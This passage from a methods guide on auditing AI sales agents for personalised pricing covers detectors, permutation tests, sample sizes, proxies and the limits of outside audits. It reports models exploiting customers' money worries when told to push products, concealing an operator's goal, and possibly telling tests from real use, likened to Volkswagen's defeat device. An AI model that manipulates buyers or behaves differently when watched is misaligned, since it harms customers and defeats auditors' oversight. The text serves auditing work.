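Deol, Contro and Brandão (2025) made an early attempt to detect chatbot product recommendations automatically in *Is this Chatbot Trying to Sell Something?* They used a language model to write 630 conversations in which a chatbot recommended a product on request, recommended one unprompted, or recommended nothing. GPT-4 sorted the conversations correctly 65.4% of the time without examples and 86.4% with one example of each kind. A much smaller model, of about 400 megabytes, reached 78.6% and could run on a shopper's own device.

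These results are useful for general assistants that slip products into ordinary conversation. They are much less useful for the hotel, because a guest who asks for a room has requested a recommendation, even if the answer is manipulative. Deol and colleagues based some of the conversations on 11 sales tactics, but the detectors didn't have to identify which one the chatbot had used.

Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Customer Never Sees the Goal*, came closer to what an auditor needs. They gave 15 models everyday choices between two options, such as a $420 refund and a $150 travel voucher, and recorded which one each model recommended. They then told the model to promote the other option. Some customers mentioned a difficulty, such as being short of money, and others said the opposite. When told to promote an option, the nine open models were 10.4 percentage points more likely to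 use the customer's finances as a reason to take it if the customer was short of money than if the customer said money was no problem.

Jiang and colleagues trained detectors to distinguish these exploitative pushes from ordinary sales talk, on a test where random guessing would be right half the time. The best detector was right 79% of the time when it read only the reply, and 83% when it also read the customer's message. Language models without this training averaged at most 62%.

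At that accuracy, a detector is better for choosing which chats to read than for counting tactics. If ten pushes in a hundred are exploitative and the detector classifies 83% of each kind correctly, it will flag about eight of the ten and also about 15 harmless ones. Its error rate can also differ between customers. With the open models, the best detector missed 15–29% of the exploitative pushes aimed at customers with a difficulty, compared with 8–16% of those aimed at other customers.

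A detector that misses pressure more often with some guests than others could make equal treatment look personalised. Suppose the hotel's agent pressures Mira in 40% of her chats and Tom in 40% of his, and the detector misses 10% of the cases with Mira and 25% of those with Tom. The auditor would record 36% for Mira and 30% for Tom. Auditors should therefore check the detector's accuracy separately for each kind of guest.

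Jiang and colleagues also tested whether a detector could tell from the text if a push came from the operator's instructions. It worked well when the instruction was open, but was little better than guessing when the operator had also told the model to hide its goal and the detector hadn't been trained on such cases. Two people who tried the same task on 50 of these replies were right 56% and 66% of the time. An auditor may therefore have good evidence that the agent exploited a guest's worries, but not that the hotel told it to. The study used invented customers and single replies, so longer chats could give different results.

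### Putting a price on persuasion

*A Cue's Hidden Price* offers a way to measure how much tactics matter, which counting them doesn't show. The method uses AI shoppers and expresses a cue's effect in money. A cue here is a sentence that promotes a product, not information about the buyer. The researchers showed a model two nearly identical products at the same price and added one such sentence to the description of one of them. They then raised that product's price in steps, up to 26% above the other's, until the model chose it only half the time. The extra price at that point is the sentence's price-equivalent.

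If the model chose the favoured product in 60% of trials when it cost 12% more and in 40% when it cost 18% more, the researchers would draw a straight line between the two results and put the price-equivalent at 15%, where the line crosses 50%. They tested six pairs of products at eight price levels, with 24 repetitions of each. They also switched which product had the sentence and which came first, because a model that always chose the first product would otherwise distort the result.

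The price test distinguishes between sentences that look equally strong when the products cost the same. GPT-4o nearly always chose headphones with the sentence "Our best-selling model, chosen by over 10,000 customers." It did the same for headphones whose description mentioned a printed serial number. But the best-seller claim was worth about 13% of the price, or $17 on a $130 pair, while the serial number was worth only about 2%.

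The result also depends on how much the shopper cares about price. In a simple model, the price-equivalent is the sentence's effect on the shopper's choice divided by the shopper's sensitivity to price. Amazon's Nova Micro chose the more expensive of two identical products 44% of the time when the price difference was 10%, so a high price-equivalent for that model is little evidence of persuasion. The researchers therefore recommend always running the price test without any promotional sentence as well.

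The hotel's auditor could show the same shopper the agent's messages to Mira and Tom about the deluxe room, and measure how much extra each version is worth to that shopper. If the shopper is an AI, the result would apply only to that model and that way of asking. It wouldn't measure Mira's willingness to pay, because the model has no budget and has to choose one of the two products.

A test with people would need a different design, because people remember earlier questions and the auditor couldn't ask one person the same thing 24 times. Instead, many people would each see one randomly chosen price, and the price-equivalent would be the point at which half of them still chose the favoured room. Participants should spend real money on at least some choices and be free to buy neither room. A wealthy group could have a higher price-equivalent than a poorer one because price matters less to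 them, even if the sentence swayed both groups equally. The ranking of tactics might also change. "Only a few left in stock" was worth at most 2% to the AI shoppers, but research on human persuasion suggests that scarcity can have a strong effect.

### Evidence to keep

A seller can change its agent overnight, so the auditor may never be able to repeat a result. For each chat, the auditor should keep:

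- The full transcript, including product cards, buttons and links, and any chats that failed or ended early.
- Screenshots or a screen recording of the chat and every page up to payment, showing labels, small print and crossed-out prices.
- The time of each message and price to the second, with the time zone. Uber objected to Consumer Reports' screenshots partly because they showed only the minute.
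- The state of the account: whether the buyer was logged in, its purchases, saved memories, earlier chats, cookies, device, app version and location.
- A network record, which is a log of what the browser and the site sent each other. It may contain a product list or a test-group label that never appeared on the screen.
- The public prices and available rooms at that moment, which the auditor needs to show that the agent left out a cheaper one.

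The network log won't normally include the agent's instructions, and some of it may be unreadable. Hannak and colleagues saved users' cookies but couldn't use them to explain the personalised results, because cookies are typically random strings. The log can also contain passwords and card details, so the auditor should store the original securely and share only a redacted copy.

The auditor can calculate a digest of each file, a short code that changes if anyone edits a single character, to show later that nobody has altered the files. *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel* (2026), a study of simulated shopping agents, publishes such a code for its saved questions and answers. If the auditor gives the codes to an independent party on the day of the test, the hotel can't plausibly claim that someone edited the transcript afterwards. It could still claim that the transcript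 was false from the start, so it helps to have a second person watch some of the chats live.

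## Telling personalisation apart from chance and from ordinary causes

Suppose the saved chats show that the hotel's agent quoted an average of £156.50 to four guests whose organisers were paying, and £150.25 to four who were paying for themselves. The agent may have responded to who was paying, but the £6.25 gap could also be chance, or the hotel could have an ordinary reason for it. The auditor should check for chance first, because a difference that disappears in a second test needs no explanation.

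### Where the noise comes from

Much of the noise comes from the model, which picks its words partly at random. An operator can turn this randomness off by setting the model's temperature to zero, so that it always picks the most probable word. Even then, the same message can get different replies, as *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) explains. Servers process many customers' messages in batches, and the batch affects the order in which the chips add numbers. Computers round as they add, so a different order can change the last digit of a result. If two words are almost equally probable, that can change which one the model picks, and the rest of the reply may then differ too. The agent's offer to Mira can therefore depend on how many other customers are using it at that moment.

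*Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) measured this effect on several kinds of chip. Probabilities close to 0 or 1 hardly changed, while those between 0.2 and 0.8 changed much more. So the agent will probably repeat a price from the pricing tool reliably, but whether it mentions a discount may be close enough to 50/50 to vary from chat to chat.

*The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026) is a tutorial on why agents behave differently from one run to the next, and it traces the variation to several parts of the system. The table adapts its list to the hotel and adds company experiments.

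| Source of noise | Example at the hotel | What an outside auditor can do |
|---|---|---|
| Model sampling | The agent mentions a discount in one reply but not the next | Repeat the chat many times |
| Servers | A busy server changes the word probabilities slightly | Run matched guests in the same minute |
| Memory | The agent recalls an earlier chat | Use a new account for each run |
| Retries and time-outs | The pricing tool is slow, so the agent gives a standard rate | Record delays and error messages |
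| Stock and time | Four rooms sell between two quotes | Run matched guests in the same minute |
| Company experiments | The hotel randomly gives half its accounts a higher price | Use many accounts |
| Model updates | A new model replaces the old one overnight | Compare only chats from the same period |

The hotel itself may not know about an update. *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) points out that cloud providers may change a model without changing its name.

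Some outcomes are also noisier than others. When Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues sent each shopping request three times, the replies differed in whether they called any product the best for 27–40% of requests, depending on the service. They differed in whether they named a product at all for only 11–13%. A small pilot with twin controls can show which outcomes are steady enough to be worth testing.

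### Twins, timing and random order

Twin controls measure all of this noise together, provided they run at the same time as the main comparison. An auditor would learn very little about quotes from a busy Friday by running twins on a quiet Tuesday.

Running matched guests at the same time removes most differences in stock and demand. The auditor should also randomise whatever could still differ: which account gets which cue, which phone and internet connection it uses, and which guest writes first. If the guest with paying organisers always wrote two seconds earlier, she might always get the last cheap room.

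*A Methodology for Information Flow Experiments* (2014), which sets out how to test what websites do with personal data, treats random assignment as the essential step. Random assignment justifies the conclusion that the cue caused the difference. Keeping conditions the same only reduces noise, so that the auditor needs fewer chats.

Test buyers can also affect one another. In one of that paper's experiments, a browser collecting Google ads on its own received 37 different ads, while one running alongside seven others received 25. Three repetitions showed the same pattern. At the hotel, the pricing tool could register eight guests asking about the same Friday as a jump in demand. That might raise everybody's quote, but with random assignment it wouldn't consistently favour one group.

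### A permutation test on eight quotes

The £6.25 gap comes from these eight invented quotes. Each came from a different account, and the auditor had drawn lots to decide which four accounts would mention the organisers.

| Who is paying | First quotes | Average |
|---|---|---|
| The organisers | £160, £158, £155, £153 | £156.50 |
| The guest | £152, £151, £150, £148 | £150.25 |

A permutation test shows how often the draw alone would produce a gap this large.

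1. Assume that the cue makes no difference. Each account would then have got the same quote whichever message it sent.
2. List every way the draw could have come out. There are 70 ways to choose four accounts from eight.
3. For each of the 70, calculate the gap between the two averages.
4. Count the gaps of at least £6.25 in either direction. There are two, the actual draw and its mirror image.
5. Divide this count by the number of possible draws.

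The result is the p-value:

p = (draws with a gap at least as large) / (all possible draws) = 2/70 ≈ 0.029

If who is paying made no difference, a gap at least this large would turn up in only 2.9% of draws. This p-value is below the conventional 5% threshold for statistical significance. It isn't the probability that the hotel is innocent, which also depends on how plausible the accusation was before the test.

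Small changes in the quotes can change the result of a test this small. If the £153 and £152 quotes had gone to the opposite groups, the gap would have been £5.75 and the p-value 4/70, or 5.7%. With only three accounts in each group, there are 20 possible draws, so the p-value could not be below 10%. A large audit has too many possible draws to list, so a computer tries several thousand at random.

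The great advantage of a permutation test is that it assumes little about how the seller behaves. In the 2014 methodology paper, two browsers collected ads for hours, and each got one kind of ad for a while and then another. Common statistical formulas assume that each observation is independent of the last, which was clearly unlikely there. A permutation test relies only on the random draw that assigned cues to accounts. If each account holds several chats, the auditor must therefore shuffle whole accounts, not single chats.

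When an audit runs over many hours, the auditor should also shuffle only within each time slot. Datta, Tschantz and Datta (2014), in *Automated Experiments on Ad Privacy Settings*, did this with AdFisher, a tool for testing how Google chooses ads. They could run only ten browsers at once, so they ran one batch after another and compared browsers only within a batch.

Suppose six pairs of guests write to the hotel, one pair an hour, while the price rises by £10 an hour. In every pair, the guest whose organisers are paying gets a quote £6 higher. If the auditor shuffles all 12 quotes freely, more than half of the draws give an average gap of at least £6 in either direction, because the hourly increases produce gaps that large by chance. If the auditor swaps guests only within pairs, only two of the 64 possible draws give a gap that large, so p is 3.1%.

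### How many chats are enough

An audit that is too small will often miss a real difference. Researchers usually aim for 80% power, which means an 80% chance of detecting a difference of a chosen size if it exists. For two equal groups and a 5% significance level, the standard approximation is:

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × (spread / gap)²

Here n is the number of chats in each group. The normal-distribution values 1.96 and 0.84 correspond to 5% significance and 80% power. The spread is the standard deviation of the quotes within a group, which the auditor can estimate from twin controls. Suppose the differences between twins in a longer pilot have a standard deviation of £17. Each difference includes the noise from two quotes, so the auditor divides by √2 and gets about £12 for a single quote. That is 8% of £150, much higher than the estimate from the first eight quotes.

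| Gap to detect | Spread of quotes | Chats per group |
|---|---|---|
| 6% (£9) | 8% | 28 |
| 3% (£4.50) | 8% | 112 |
| 1.5% (£2.25) | 8% | 447 |
| 3% (£4.50) | 4% | 28 |

An audit must be four times as large to detect a gap half the size. Running matched guests at the same moment saves a lot of work because it reduces the spread, and halving the spread cuts the audit to about a quarter of its size.

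The calculation also assumes that every chat comes from a different account. Chats from one account tend to resemble each other, perhaps because the hotel has put that account in a price test. The auditor can allow for this by multiplying the number of chats by:

1 + (m − 1) × ρ

Here m is the number of chats per account and ρ is the correlation between quotes to the same account. With four chats per account and a correlation of 0.3, the multiplier is 1.9. Each group then needs 213 chats instead of 112, which means 54 accounts with four chats each. With ten chats per account, each group would need 42 accounts and 415 chats. At this correlation, each group needs at least 34 accounts, however many chats each account holds. If new accounts are easy to create, one chat from each of 112 accounts per group takes the least work.

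For steering, the outcome is often a yes or no, such as whether the agent recommends the deluxe room first. If the rates in the two groups are p₁ and p₂, the approximation becomes:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

Small effects take many more buyers to detect than large ones. In the bookshop experiment by Salvi and colleagues, 22.4% of people chose a sponsored book when they used a search page, compared with 61.2% when an agent tried to persuade them. Telling those two rates apart takes about 22 buyers per group. When the agent listed sponsored books first but didn't try to persuade, the rate was 26.8%, and telling that apart from 22.4% takes about 1,500 buyers per group. Salvi and colleagues had planned for about 400 per group, enough to detect a difference of roughly 10 points. With groups of that size, they had only about a 30% chance of detecting a true difference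 of 4.4 points, so their failure to find one is weak evidence that listing sponsored books first has no effect.

These rates compare ways of selling, not kinds of buyer, and a hotel may steer Mira only slightly more than Tom. An auditor who can run only 100 chats should therefore look for large differences and state that the audit could have missed small ones.

### Deciding in advance what to test

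An auditor who tests 20 cues that have no effect has about a 64% chance of finding at least one "significant" difference at the 5% level, if the tests are independent. Checking the results repeatedly and stopping at the first p-value below 5% also makes false alarms more likely. With five evenly spaced checks, the chance of one rises from 5% to about 14%.

The main protection is pre-registration, which means filing a dated plan with an independent party before collecting any data. The hotel's auditor would name the main cue and outcome, the statistical test, the number of chats and the rule for stopping. The plan should also cover how to handle chats that end without a price. Auditors can depart from the plan if they disclose it. Salvi and colleagues changed their main type of regression, disclosed the change and reported that the planned regression gave almost identical results.

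An auditor who may not know what to look for at first can explore with one set of chats and test with another. Born, Curhan and Bowles (2026) did this in *AI Advice Reinforces Traditional Gender Roles*, a study of advice on job negotiations. They first collected 6,000 open-ended replies and drew up a list of 25 things that a candidate might negotiate. They then pre-registered a second study, in which four models ranked those 25 terms in 80,000 queries about candidates who differed only in their names and pronouns. The rankings differed significantly between men and women for 24 of the 25 terms. The exception was wellness programmes, which the replies in the first study had seemed to recommend mostly to women.

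AdFisher automates the same idea. It searches one part of the data for any pattern that separates the two groups, then tests only that pattern on the rest. This could help with sales talk, where an auditor might never think to check whether only guests with paying organisers hear the word "quiet".

If the plan includes several cues, the auditor must also correct for the number of tests. The simplest method, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% limit by that number. The Benjamini–Hochberg method is less strict. It ranks the p-values from smallest to largest and gives each its own limit, which is 5% times its rank divided by the number of tests. The auditor finds the largest p-value within its limit and counts that result, and every result with a smaller p-value, as significant. Here are both methods applied to five invented results.

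| Cue | p-value | Bonferroni limit | Benjamini–Hochberg limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is paying | 0.004 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Past bookings | 0.012 | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| Phone | 0.028 | 0.01 | 0.03 |
| Postcode | 0.041 | 0.01 | 0.04 |
| Writing style | 0.300 | 0.01 | 0.05 |

Without correction, four cues would count as significant, compared with three under Benjamini–Hochberg and one under Bonferroni. Bonferroni limits the chance of even one false finding to 5%, while Benjamini–Hochberg limits the expected share of false findings among those the auditor accepts. Salvi and colleagues used a strict correction like Bonferroni for their planned comparisons and Benjamini–Hochberg for exploratory ones. A regulator could sensibly use the looser method to choose which cues to investigate further and the stricter one before accusing a company. With five cues, the stricter limit raises the number of chats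 needed to detect a 3% gap from 112 per group to 167.

Statistical significance also doesn't measure the size of a difference. With 80,000 queries, even a trivial price gap can be significant, so the auditor should always report the gap in pounds and its margin of error.

Repeating the audit is a further safeguard. In May, Datta and colleagues found that Google showed ads for coaching towards highly paid jobs more often to simulated men than to simulated women. Three later tests, one of them on a different news site, found no significant difference. Visiting pages about substance abuse changed the ads in all four tests, which is much stronger evidence of a lasting practice. The gender difference may still have been real but short-lived, perhaps because an advertiser ended a campaign.

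### Ruling out ordinary causes

A difference that remains after these tests is probably real, but the hotel may still have an ordinary reason for it. The first possibility is that some guests cost more to serve. The hotel might say that it charges more for bookings paid for by organisers because it has to send an invoice. The auditor can have every guest ask for an invoice, or none of them, and see whether the gap remains. If the cost can't be made equal, the auditor can compare it with the price gap, since an invoice that costs £2 to process can't fully explain a £6 difference.

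A price gap between test buyers may also come from a membership price that is open to anyone. *Full list of companies FTC probing over "personalized pricing"* (James, 2026) reports that the FTC's inquiry into nine large companies covers loyalty programmes as well as personal data. An auditor can rule out membership as the cause by enrolling every test buyer in the programme, or none of them. Any gap that remains has another cause. The auditor should also check that anyone can join on published terms, because a "membership" that the hotel offers only to selected guests is itself a way of personalising prices.

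A random price test is harder to rule out, because an account may keep the price it first drew. Suppose the hotel randomly gives each account £145 or £155, and the auditor has two accounts for each of two cues. The chance that both accounts in one group get the high price and both in the other get the low one is one in eight. Running each account a hundred times would only repeat the same four draws. With 40 accounts per group, both prices should appear about equally often in each group if the hotel assigns them at random.

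The pattern of prices across products gives another clue. Slides on the Instacart investigation, published by UNCTAD, the United Nations trade and development body, quote the company as saying it assigned customers to test groups at random "by product". But the slides also report only four to eight price tiers in each shop, with all shoppers in a tier seeing the same price for any given item. If Instacart had randomised each product separately, there should have been far more combinations of prices. The tiers look more like one assignment per shopper, though "by product" may have meant something else. A single assignment per shopper can still be random, so the auditor also has to test whether anything about the shoppers predicts their tier.

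Finally, the agent may be trying to fit its advice to a need. It may recommend the deluxe room to guests whose organisers are paying because it assumes they care more about comfort. To test this, the auditor can have both guests ask for the most comfortable room and, in a separate run, the cheapest one that meets the same needs. A difference that came only from guessing at their tastes should shrink or disappear once both state the same preference. When Priyanshu and colleagues had invented users ask for the most comfortable option, the personal agents recommended more expensive products to everyone, but still recommended the most expensive ones to wealthy users.

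A seller could also say that the prices differ because the products do. *Can LLM Agents Price Competitively?* draws this distinction for agents that choose a different product and price for each customer. But it accepts that groups of customers with similar preferences can overlap with protected groups, and recommends that sellers check for unequal prices. The hotel's auditor would need to make the same check if guests from one ethnic group kept being offered more expensive rooms.

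### Equal prices for equally costly buyers

Strack and Yang (2025), in *Non-Discriminatory Personalized Pricing*, give a precise rule for comparing prices between two protected groups. Among buyers who cost the same to serve, both groups must face the same distribution of prices:

P(price is in M | cost c, group A) = P(price is in M | cost c, group B)

This must hold for every cost c and every set of prices M. If 30% of the men who would cost the hotel £40 get quotes between £140 and £150, then 30% of the women who would cost it £40 must also get quotes in that range.

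Strack and Yang illustrate the rule with American lending law, under which black and white borrowers with the same expected cost of default must get the same interest rates. The US consumer finance regulator investigated the bank Wells Fargo over how often it gave women and black applicants discretionary reductions of 0.25 to 0.75 percentage points. A sales agent could create the same problem by quoting everyone £150 and giving discounts unevenly.

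Under this rule, comparing averages isn't enough. Suppose every man gets a quote of £150, while half the women get £140 and half get £160. Both groups average £150, but the distributions differ. To detect this, an auditor can compare the shares of men and women quoted a given price or less, and find the price where those shares differ most. In this example, no men and 50% of women are quoted £140 or less, a difference of 50 percentage points. The same permutation test then shows how often chance would produce a difference at least that large.

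A seller that follows the rule can still personalise prices a great deal. In Strack and Yang's model, the seller's most profitable method is to pair each buyer in one group with a buyer in the other and charge both the same price. The seller can still charge more to people who are willing to pay more, and some people who value the product at more than it costs to supply still go without. Either group may benefit. The rule also wouldn't stop the hotel charging Mira more for seeming wealthy, as long as prices had the same distribution for men and women who cost the same to serve.

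Strack and Yang also consider a stricter rule that covers the prices people pay as well as those they are offered. In their model, this rule helps the group that values the product more and harms the other group. Test buyers can't check compliance with it, because they never have to decide whether the room is worth the money.

A regulator might tolerate small price differences. In *Fairness-aware Contextual Dynamic Pricing with Strategic Buyers*, Liu and Sun (2025) set a fixed cap on the price difference between otherwise similar buyers in two groups. If the cap were £2, the auditor would have to show that the true gap was above £2, which takes more evidence than showing that it was above zero.

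### Why removing one attribute leaves proxies

A seller can break the equal-cost rule without knowing anyone's group. The hotel could delete ethnicity from its records and still break the rule by setting prices by postcode when guests from both postcodes cost the same to serve.

| | Quote | Share of group A | Share of group B |
|---|---|---|---|
| First postcode | £160 | 80% | 20% |
| Second postcode | £150 | 20% | 80% |
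| Average quote | | £158 | £152 |

The postcode is a proxy, meaning that it partly indicates which group a buyer belongs to. Two test buyers with the same postcode but names typical of different groups would get identical quotes. This would show only that the names make no difference, but the auditor might wrongly clear the hotel. To apply the equal-cost rule, the auditor must also vary the postcode, then weight the quotes by how many members of each group live in each place.

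Deleting the postcode as well may not help. *Private Again* (2026) cites the legal scholars Prince and Schwarcz, who argue that a sophisticated model that isn't given a protected characteristic will use any available data that partly reveals it. The paper suggests that buyers' own AI agents could prevent this by withholding their location, purchase history and other personal details. That would probably reduce the problem, although an agent's requests can still reveal details about its user.

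Ordinary writing also contains proxies for traits such as race, gender and age. In *Language Models Change Facts Based on the Way You Talk*, Kearney, Binns and Gal (2025) found that signs of these three traits in a user's writing consistently influenced language models' answers in five areas, including advice on salaries. A guest's way of writing is harder for an operator to remove than a database field.

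Hiding one attribute is a useful test. When Priyanshu and colleagues hid users' jobs or neighbourhoods, most of the wealth gap remained, but hiding users' finances nearly eliminated it. An outside auditor can't hide a field in the hotel's records, but can create accounts that lack it, such as accounts for guests with no past bookings.

The seller may also have a mistaken impression of the buyer. Liu and Sun cite research on American mortgages in which the measured gaps for minority borrowers were 11–14% larger when researchers used the race lenders had recorded instead of the race applicants reported. Varying a test buyer's name or dialect therefore measures how the agent treats people who seem to belong to a group.

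### A rule, an instruction or a habit

A real difference with no ordinary cause could have come about in three ways. The hotel may have a rule in its pricing software, such as adding £10 for guests with expensive past bookings. It may have given the model an instruction, such as "offer discounts only to guests who seem likely to leave". Or the model may tend to treat some guests differently even though nobody at the hotel asked it to.

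Such habits are well documented. The negotiation study by Born and colleagues involved no seller, and nobody asked the models to favour men, yet all four recommended higher salary targets to men than to equally qualified women. The gap was widest for Claude Sonnet 4.6 ($15,915) and narrowest for Llama 3.3 70B ($1,594). A hotel could therefore create or widen a gap between its guests by switching models, even if its instructions stayed the same.

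An outside auditor has several ways to tell the three apart. The table shows what each explanation would usually predict.

| Test | Pricing rule | Instruction to the model | Habit of the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open the ordinary booking page from the same accounts | Gap appears there too | Gap only in the chat | Gap only in the chat |
| Repeat the same chat many times | Nearly the same gap each time | Gap varies | Gap varies |
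| Send the chat to the underlying model with neutral instructions | No gap | Little or no gap | Similar gap |
| Test other companies' agents that use the same model | No shared pattern | No shared pattern | Similar pattern |

The booking page is the best place to start, because it normally displays a price without using the language model. If accounts with expensive histories see £160 there and the others see £150, the model didn't cause the gap. If the gap appears only in the chat, a pricing rule is less likely but still possible, since the hotel could have separate pricing software for its agent.

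Changing a cue in small steps can also help. The auditor could create accounts whose past rooms cost an average of £80, £100, £120 or £140 a night. A simple rule would probably produce a sudden jump, for example from £150 to £160 once the average passes £110. A model that sets discounts case by case would be more likely to offer them a little less often at each step. But some pricing software also changes prices gradually, so a smooth pattern is only weak evidence that the model is responsible.

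Telling an instruction from a habit is much harder. The most direct method is to send the same conversation to the underlying model through its API, with neutral instructions and the same prices. If the model still favours guests who pay for themselves, a habit could explain the hotel agent's behaviour. However, the hotel may not reveal which model it uses, and Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues found large differences between the sources cited by chatbot websites and by the matching APIs. If the model shows no such preference through the API, the auditor may just have tested the wrong model or left out something important.

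The auditor may not need to know exactly which model the agent uses. Priyanshu and colleagues found that GPT, Gemini and Qwen models largely agreed on which invented users should get expensive recommendations, with correlations between 0.74 and 0.95. An auditor could send the hotel's agent 32 guests like those in the study and check whether it ranks them as those models did. A close match would make it more plausible that the ranking comes from a habit of the underlying model. It wouldn't rule out an instruction from the hotel, because telling the agent to sell deluxe rooms to wealthy guests might produce almost the same ranking.

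A case where the two explanations predict different things is more informative. A model's habit should have little to do with the hotel's profits. Suppose the hotel starts advertising its new suites but not an equally expensive set of rooms. If the agent then begins pushing only the suites, and only to guests with paying organisers, an instruction is the better explanation. Timing can also help. If several companies' agents change in the same way on the day their shared model is updated, the model is the likely cause.

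The agent's own explanation for quoting £160 is poor evidence, because a language model can produce a plausible reason whether or not it is the true one. Datta and colleagues faced a similar limit with Google, where they could show that a user's settings changed the ads but couldn't tell whether Google or an advertiser was responsible.

A hotel's instruction and a model's habit can also combine. The hotel might write "use your judgement about discounts", and the model might then favour guests who pay for themselves. To measure how much each contributes, the auditor has to replay the same chat without that sentence, which requires access to the hotel's own prompt.

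## What an audit from outside can miss

Suppose the auditor runs 112 chats in each group and finds that guests get the same quotes whoever is paying. This falls far short of proving that the hotel treats everyone alike, though the hotel might publish it as proof. The audit had an 80% chance of detecting a 3% gap caused by one cue, among accounts the auditor had created, in the weeks it ran. A hotel that personalises prices in some other way could easily pass.

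### Test buyers have no past

Suppose the hotel adds 20% for guests who have spent more than £5,000 with it in three years. The auditor's accounts are a few weeks old, so the rule never applies to them. The hotel might also look up each guest's email address in income data bought from another company, but a new address would not be in that data. Either way, every test buyer gets the normal price and the twin controls agree.

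Wang, Ho and Koyejo (2025), in *The Inadequacy of Offline LLM Evaluations*, measured how much a chatbot's answers can differ between real accounts and requests with no user history. They paid 800 users of ChatGPT and Gemini to ask 13 questions from their own accounts, and sent the same questions through the API without any user information. When the question asked for companies, 93% of the API answers named Tesla, compared with 35% of the answers from real accounts. The real accounts also gave more varied answers to all nine questions that asked for recommendations. Some of that variety may come from differences between the chatbot websites and the API rather than from users' histories, and the study didn't cover prices.

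The researchers also tried to imitate real users. Giving the models other people's old conversations produced too little variety, while giving them invented profiles tended to produce too much. An auditor therefore can't assume that an invented history works like a real one. The seller's system may also ignore it. *Revisiting Algorithmic Audits of TikTok* (2025) used data obtained under the GDPR to check an audit with fake users, and found that TikTok's recommendation system may have ignored some of those users' actions.

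The best remedy is a panel of real customers who each request the room from their own account and, at the same moment, from a clean one. Wang and colleagues paid participants $12 an hour and asked only 13 questions because people dropped out of longer surveys. If the share of volunteers who send in usable data is as low as in Groundwork Collaborative's Instacart test, getting usable data from 150 guests would take about 340 volunteers. Paying them $12 an hour for half an hour each would cost roughly $2,000, before recruitment, software and staff.

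### A surcharge for one guest in fifty

Suppose the hotel adds 20% for 2% of its guests and charges everyone else the normal price. If the auditor compares a random group of real guests with clean accounts, the average quotes differ by only 0.4%. With a spread of 8%, detecting that difference takes about 6,300 chats per group by the usual sample-size formula. A panel of 100 random guests has a 13% chance (0.98¹⁰⁰) of including no one the hotel targets, in which case no statistical test could find the surcharge.

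Srivastava (2026), in *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation*, gives a formula for how many tests it takes to meet a rare case at least once:

m ≥ ln(1/η) / ε

Here m is the number of guests, ε is the share of them who would get the surcharge, and η is the acceptable chance of missing them all. If 2% of guests would get the surcharge and the auditor accepts a 5% chance of missing them all, the auditor needs about 150 guests. If the hotel targets one guest in a thousand, the auditor needs about 3,000.

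The auditor also has to notice the surcharge. With an 8% spread, about 0.6% of ordinary quotes would be at least 20% too high by chance, so a panel of 150 would probably include about one. Asking each guest for four quotes and averaging them halves the spread to 4%. The auditor could then flag anyone whose average is at least 14% above the normal price. This would catch a targeted guest 93% of the time and wrongly flag only about one in 4,300 ordinary guests.

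This search for outliers takes 600 chats and has a 94% chance of flagging at least one targeted guest. The test of averages needs more than 12,500 chats in total for an 80% chance of detection. The comparison assumes the noise follows a bell curve and each chat is independent. A random price test would break the independence assumption, because an unlucky account might get the high price all four times. The auditor should treat a flagged guest as a lead and run new chats to see whether the gap appears only when that guest is logged in.

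Searching for outliers works badly when a price difference is small and common. If the hotel adds 3% for half its guests, each guest charged more has about a 0.3% chance of exceeding the 14% threshold. A test of averages would detect this difference with 112 chats per group, provided the auditor knew which cue distinguished the two halves. It makes sense to plan both tests in advance.

The audit needs many chats mainly because the auditor doesn't know whom the hotel targets. If the auditor guesses correctly and can imitate those guests, detecting a 20% gap takes only about four chats per group. A tip from a former employee could therefore save thousands of chats.

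Volunteers may also be unrepresentative, because the guests a hotel would most like to overcharge probably won't answer questions for $12 an hour. If targeted guests make up 2% of customers but only 0.5% of volunteers, a panel of 150 has a 47% chance of including none of them, compared with 5% if volunteers matched the customer base. The auditor can recruit more people who are wealthy or travel often, but they will expect higher pay.

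### When the seller recognises the tester

A seller that recognises a tester can treat the tester better than its customers. A well-known example comes from car emissions tests. According to the US Environmental Protection Agency's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations*, Volkswagen and its sister companies sold about 590,000 diesel vehicles with software that detected official emissions tests and turned the emissions controls fully on only during them. On the road, the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides.

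Researchers at West Virginia University found the discrepancy by measuring the cars' emissions on the road. Besch, Thiruvengadam and Kappanna (2014) fitted three diesel cars with portable equipment and drove them along set routes. WVU Today (2015), the university's news service, reports that one Volkswagen's nitrogen oxide emissions were 15 to 35 times the legal limit, and the other's were 5 to 20 times the limit. Both had passed in the laboratory, according to Thiruvengadam (2019), in *WVU Emissions Research and the VW Saga "Dieselgate"*. The third car, a BMW, had low emissions both in the laboratory and on the road, so the road test itself was unlikely to explain the Volkswagens' high readings.

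The university received only about $69,000 for the project. Its researchers didn't find the software, and Thiruvengadam says data from three cars couldn't have identified it. California's regulator investigated in detail, and Volkswagen engineers admitted the deception nearly 16 months after the university's report.

An AI sales agent could have the same problem without anyone planning it. For example, a hotel's fraud filter might restrict suspicious accounts to the standard price. Srivastava also cites research suggesting that language models can sometimes distinguish a test from real use. The best remedy is to observe the same system by a second route, which worked for the cars.

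*Leveraging Imperfect Sources to Detect Fairwashing in Black-Box Auditing* (Garcia Bourrée, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2023) examines audits in which a company gives auditors a special interface. It proves that an auditor who sees only that interface can't distinguish an honest company from one that shows auditors a compliant substitute, no matter how many queries the auditor makes. The auditor needs a second source that the company doesn't control, such as the answers that ordinary users see.

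The two sources needn't match perfectly, but the auditor needs to know how often they would disagree if the company were honest, and mustn't take that figure from the company. In a simulation using income data, 127 cross-checks in an audit of 750 queries detected the manipulation 70% of the time. Each cross-check uses part of the budget for measuring the unfairness itself.

The hotel's auditor can compare the quotes that test buyers and real guests get for the same room at the same moment. If real guests consistently get higher quotes, the hotel may be responding to their histories or may have recognised the test buyers. In both cases, the clean result for test buyers doesn't apply to real guests.

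### What theory proves about outside audits

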